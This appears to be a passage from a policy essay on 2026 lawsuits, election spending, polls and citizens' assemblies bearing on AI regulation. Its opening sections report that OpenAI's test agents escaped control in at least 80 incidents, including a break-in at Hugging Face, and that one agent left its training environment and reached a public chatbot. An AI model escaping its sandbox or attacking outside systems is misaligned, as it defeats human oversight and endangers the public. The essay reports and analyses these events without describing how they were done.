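California's case is about the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the office says, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state also says that OpenAI promised the public strict controls and constant oversight but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

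California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. The office opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company for evidence. In its complaint, it describes OpenAI's response as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If the case survives OpenAI's first objections, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over more evidence. The public might then learn why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue in June, a question the outside investigators did not examine.

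OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Its complaint about being singled out is reasonable as a matter of fairness but weak as a legal defence, since other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's promises true.

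The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because a judge can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. For the nuisance claim, the state must show that the testing harmed or endangered a large part of the public, but the known break-ins caused little physical or financial harm. Public nuisance claims over products have had mixed results. California courts made paint companies pay to remove lead from homes, but Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance verdict against an opioid maker.

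The penalties are hard to predict because California's law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and the judge decides what counts as one. The maximum would be $200,000 if the judge counted each of the 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted each of a million misled customers. The court order matters more for deployment, because it could put OpenAI's testing under a judge's supervision for years.

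The four nonprofits have a harder case to make. They want to freeze new frontier models at all five companies, and they rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Boston 25 News) cites Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) adds that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The groups also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

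Unlike Bonta, the groups can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves, a rule that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. They say they had to move staff and money from other work to deal with the dangers. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association suing an insurer, provided the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit. So the claim is plausible, but a judge will want to see what work the groups gave up.

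The companies can also argue that California's legislature already considered frontier AI and chose to require disclosure rather than ban stronger models. A judge may be reluctant to impose a ban that legislators did not. Even a sympathetic judge would have to decide what "more capable" means, and the dispute over perplexity shows how much the answer depends on the measure used.

A narrower order would be more realistic. The court could, for example, forbid companies from testing hacking agents on internet-connected computers until outside experts had checked the set-up. That would directly address the 2026 incidents without requiring a judge to rank models.

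### What earlier legal pressure achieved

Florida has asked for more than California has. In June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman over harm to children and other users, and in September he asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without independent approval. The motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

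Uthmeier's motion did not prompt OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that the company had announced the pause the previous Friday, after an agent got out of its training environment and reached a public chatbot. Florida's consumer law allows orders that apply within the state, but OpenAI builds its models elsewhere. Bonta has a better chance of controlling development because OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

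State officials had more success in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a for-profit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could delay or stop the change because they supervise charities. Public Citizen had asked California to review OpenAI's nonprofit status the year before. In September 2025, after parents sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide, the two attorneys general warned the company about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI had announced parental controls two days earlier, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

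In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed OpenAI's restructuring on conditions. One was that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board would keep the power to order safety measures, including halting a model's release. No AI law required this, but public officials had changed who inside the company could block a release. The committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, so outsiders still can't force it to act. Campaigners who had argued for years that the nonprofit should keep control can fairly claim part of the credit.

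Campaigning against a company can be expensive. During the dispute over its restructuring, OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode and several other small groups. Its lawyer said the company wanted to know whether competitors were funding them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The groups denied any ties to Elon Musk or Meta. Asking who pays for a campaign is legitimate, but a small group may give up if it has to hire lawyers every time it criticises a company.

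### Money in the 2026 elections

Two large political networks fought over AI rules in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules in place of state ones. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures:

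| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Bores's primary | $15 million for Bores | $8 million against Bores |

Other counts are lower because they cover only certain kinds of spending or stop before the election. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's figures up to 20 October, based on official filings. By then, groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent $39 million on federal races, and Leading the Future had spent about $34 million. The side asking for regulation spent more by either count.

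Leading the Future's better success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. An analysis by The Intercept found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). When Leading the Future took risks, it often lost. For example, it spent more than $4 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, who lost.

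Industry donors spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June by 39% to 35%. His defeat gained them little, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also supports regulation. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack advertisements and that the backlash against them helped the campaign. The effect of the advertisements is hard to isolate, because Bores also had $15 million in support.

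The race also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after strong objections from OpenAI's employees. This is good evidence that a coalition changed a decision, and its members were people a frontier company can't easily replace.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House with Public First's help. They will be able to write federal bills, though Trump can still veto them. Some of the winners Leading the Future backed may also disappoint it. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules.

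### What the polls asked

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulation, but the size of the majority depends on the question. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) quotes the wording of a Gallup poll. *New Poll* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes a survey in which people chose between opposing statements. FLI published the survey alongside its declaration.

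| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | US adults | Should government "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| FLI, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Which of two opposing statements is closer to your view? | More than 80% for human oversight and company accountability |
| CNBC, autumn 2026 | Registered voters | Should companies pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, or continue? | 52% pause, 32% continue |
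| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Voters | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two-thirds more harm |

Gallup's question mentions a drawback, which makes the 80% more impressive, but it leaves out China and higher prices, which opponents of regulation usually raise. The word "maintain" also suggests that adequate rules already exist, and people who care only about their personal data could say yes. FLI's survey has a sampling error of only about three points, but a sponsor that writes both statements in each pair can make one of them hard to reject.

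Support falls to 52% on CNBC's question, which is the closest to an actual decision about development. The gap between 80% and 52% is roughly the difference between how many people want rules and how many want companies to stop until the rules exist. The polls asked different people at different times, so the comparison is only rough.

Pollsters also disagree about how much the issue matters to voters. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. Because the question combined the two, that figure could include voters who were angry about electricity bills but had no opinion on frontier models. HR NEWS wrote just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres in 2026.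 Unlike polls, those votes bound developers, but they did not settle which models a company may release.

### Citizens' assemblies and public input

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would think after hearing the arguments, whereas a poll records what they think beforehand. The organisers invite thousands of people at random, then choose from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups with a facilitator. They either vote on recommendations at the end or answer the same survey before and after the discussion.

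A citizens' assembly's recommendations bind nobody unless someone with authority has promised to act on them. In 2018, Ireland's government put its assembly's advice on abortion to a referendum, and voters changed the constitution. France used a similar method for climate policy, but President Macron rejected some of the assembly's proposals and weakened others after promising to pass them on "without filter".

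Taiwan's digital ministry used an assembly to decide what to do about online fraud, including advertisements with AI-generated images of celebrities. It texted 200,000 random phone numbers and, from the people who volunteered, chose a group that matched the population. In March 2024, 447 of them met online in small groups for a day. Software developed at Stanford University managed speaking turns, and experts answered the groups' questions.

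Participants strongly supported making platforms check who was paying for advertisements and holding them responsible when scams got through. In July, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify advertisers. Under the law, a platform that leaves up a fraudulent advertisement after a warning can share liability for the victims' losses.

The law closely matches the assembly's advice, but the government was already preparing anti-fraud measures, and voters were angry about scams. The assembly therefore probably did more to make the law easier to pass and harder for platforms to attack as censorship than to supply the idea. Only about one in 450 people who got the text message took part, so the group may have been unusually interested in the subject, and matching volunteers by age and region does not correct for that.

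In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, so the researchers could look for statements supported by different groups rather than by only one large group.

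The researchers turned the popular statements into a list of principles and trained a small model on it, then trained a similar model on Anthropic's own list for comparison. The two lists overlapped by about half, and the public's list put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias.

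Anthropic did not release the public's model, but it used a principle on disability rights from the experiment to train Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. Public input therefore changed a commercial model slightly, but the researchers chose which statements to merge or remove, and the company chose which principle to keep. Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted to stop Claude 3's release, and they could not have done so.

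In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of asking more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible chatbot answers. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with several companies, including Meta and Cohere, on a forum for people in the United States and India about AI agents.

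These exercises cover how a model should behave once it is on sale. None of them lets the public decide whether a company should release a model or how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Companies now answer the second question themselves, but it suits an assembly well because it is about values as much as engineering.

### Does public pressure deserve more influence?

The argument from legitimacy is that people whom AI could harm should have some say in the risks a company takes. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, the patients suffer even if they have never used AI, and the company's shareholders and customers don't represent them. American voters don't represent patients in Kenya either, yet most of the successful pressure in 2025 and 2026 came from Americans.

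Voters do not need to understand aircraft engines to say how safe flying should be. A sensible division for AI would similarly let an assembly or legislature set the acceptable risk and have a safety institute judge whether a model stays within it. Critics say the public knows too little, since few voters could judge whether a jailbreak matters or a test was realistic, and much of the evidence is secret. This objection is stronger against a poll, where people answer a complicated question in seconds, than against an assembly, where they have heard from experts.

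Public attention also shifts quickly. Coxon's post dominated the news in September because it followed a summer of break-ins, and a quiet year could reduce public interest. Companies can wait for interest to fade before they drop a promise. Laws and court orders last longer, so campaigners have good reason to accept a weak statute while people are paying attention, as RAISE's supporters did. But legislators may then consider the problem solved.

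Companies fund much of the campaigning on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear to get rules that only it can easily follow. From the other direction, CAIS says that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety groups, and that this discourages those groups from criticising the company. This exaggerates, since governments and other foundations also fund safety work. But the dependence could grow, because Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares.

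The money has not prevented public criticism so far. Safety campaigners attacked Anthropic's draft bill within days, and more than 1,000 people signed the statement against the company. Criticism that a grant-funded group decided not to publish is harder to detect. Campaigns would be easier to trust if they named their large donors, but Leading the Future's network includes a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements on political issues without naming its own.

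Companies can also ignore advice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that developers were backing away from their promises, months after the Pro-Human declaration and during a year of growing public worry. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, nobody outside the company had a right to object. If the San Francisco judge orders OpenAI to change how it tests its models, however, the company will have to obey any part of the order that stays in force while it appeals.
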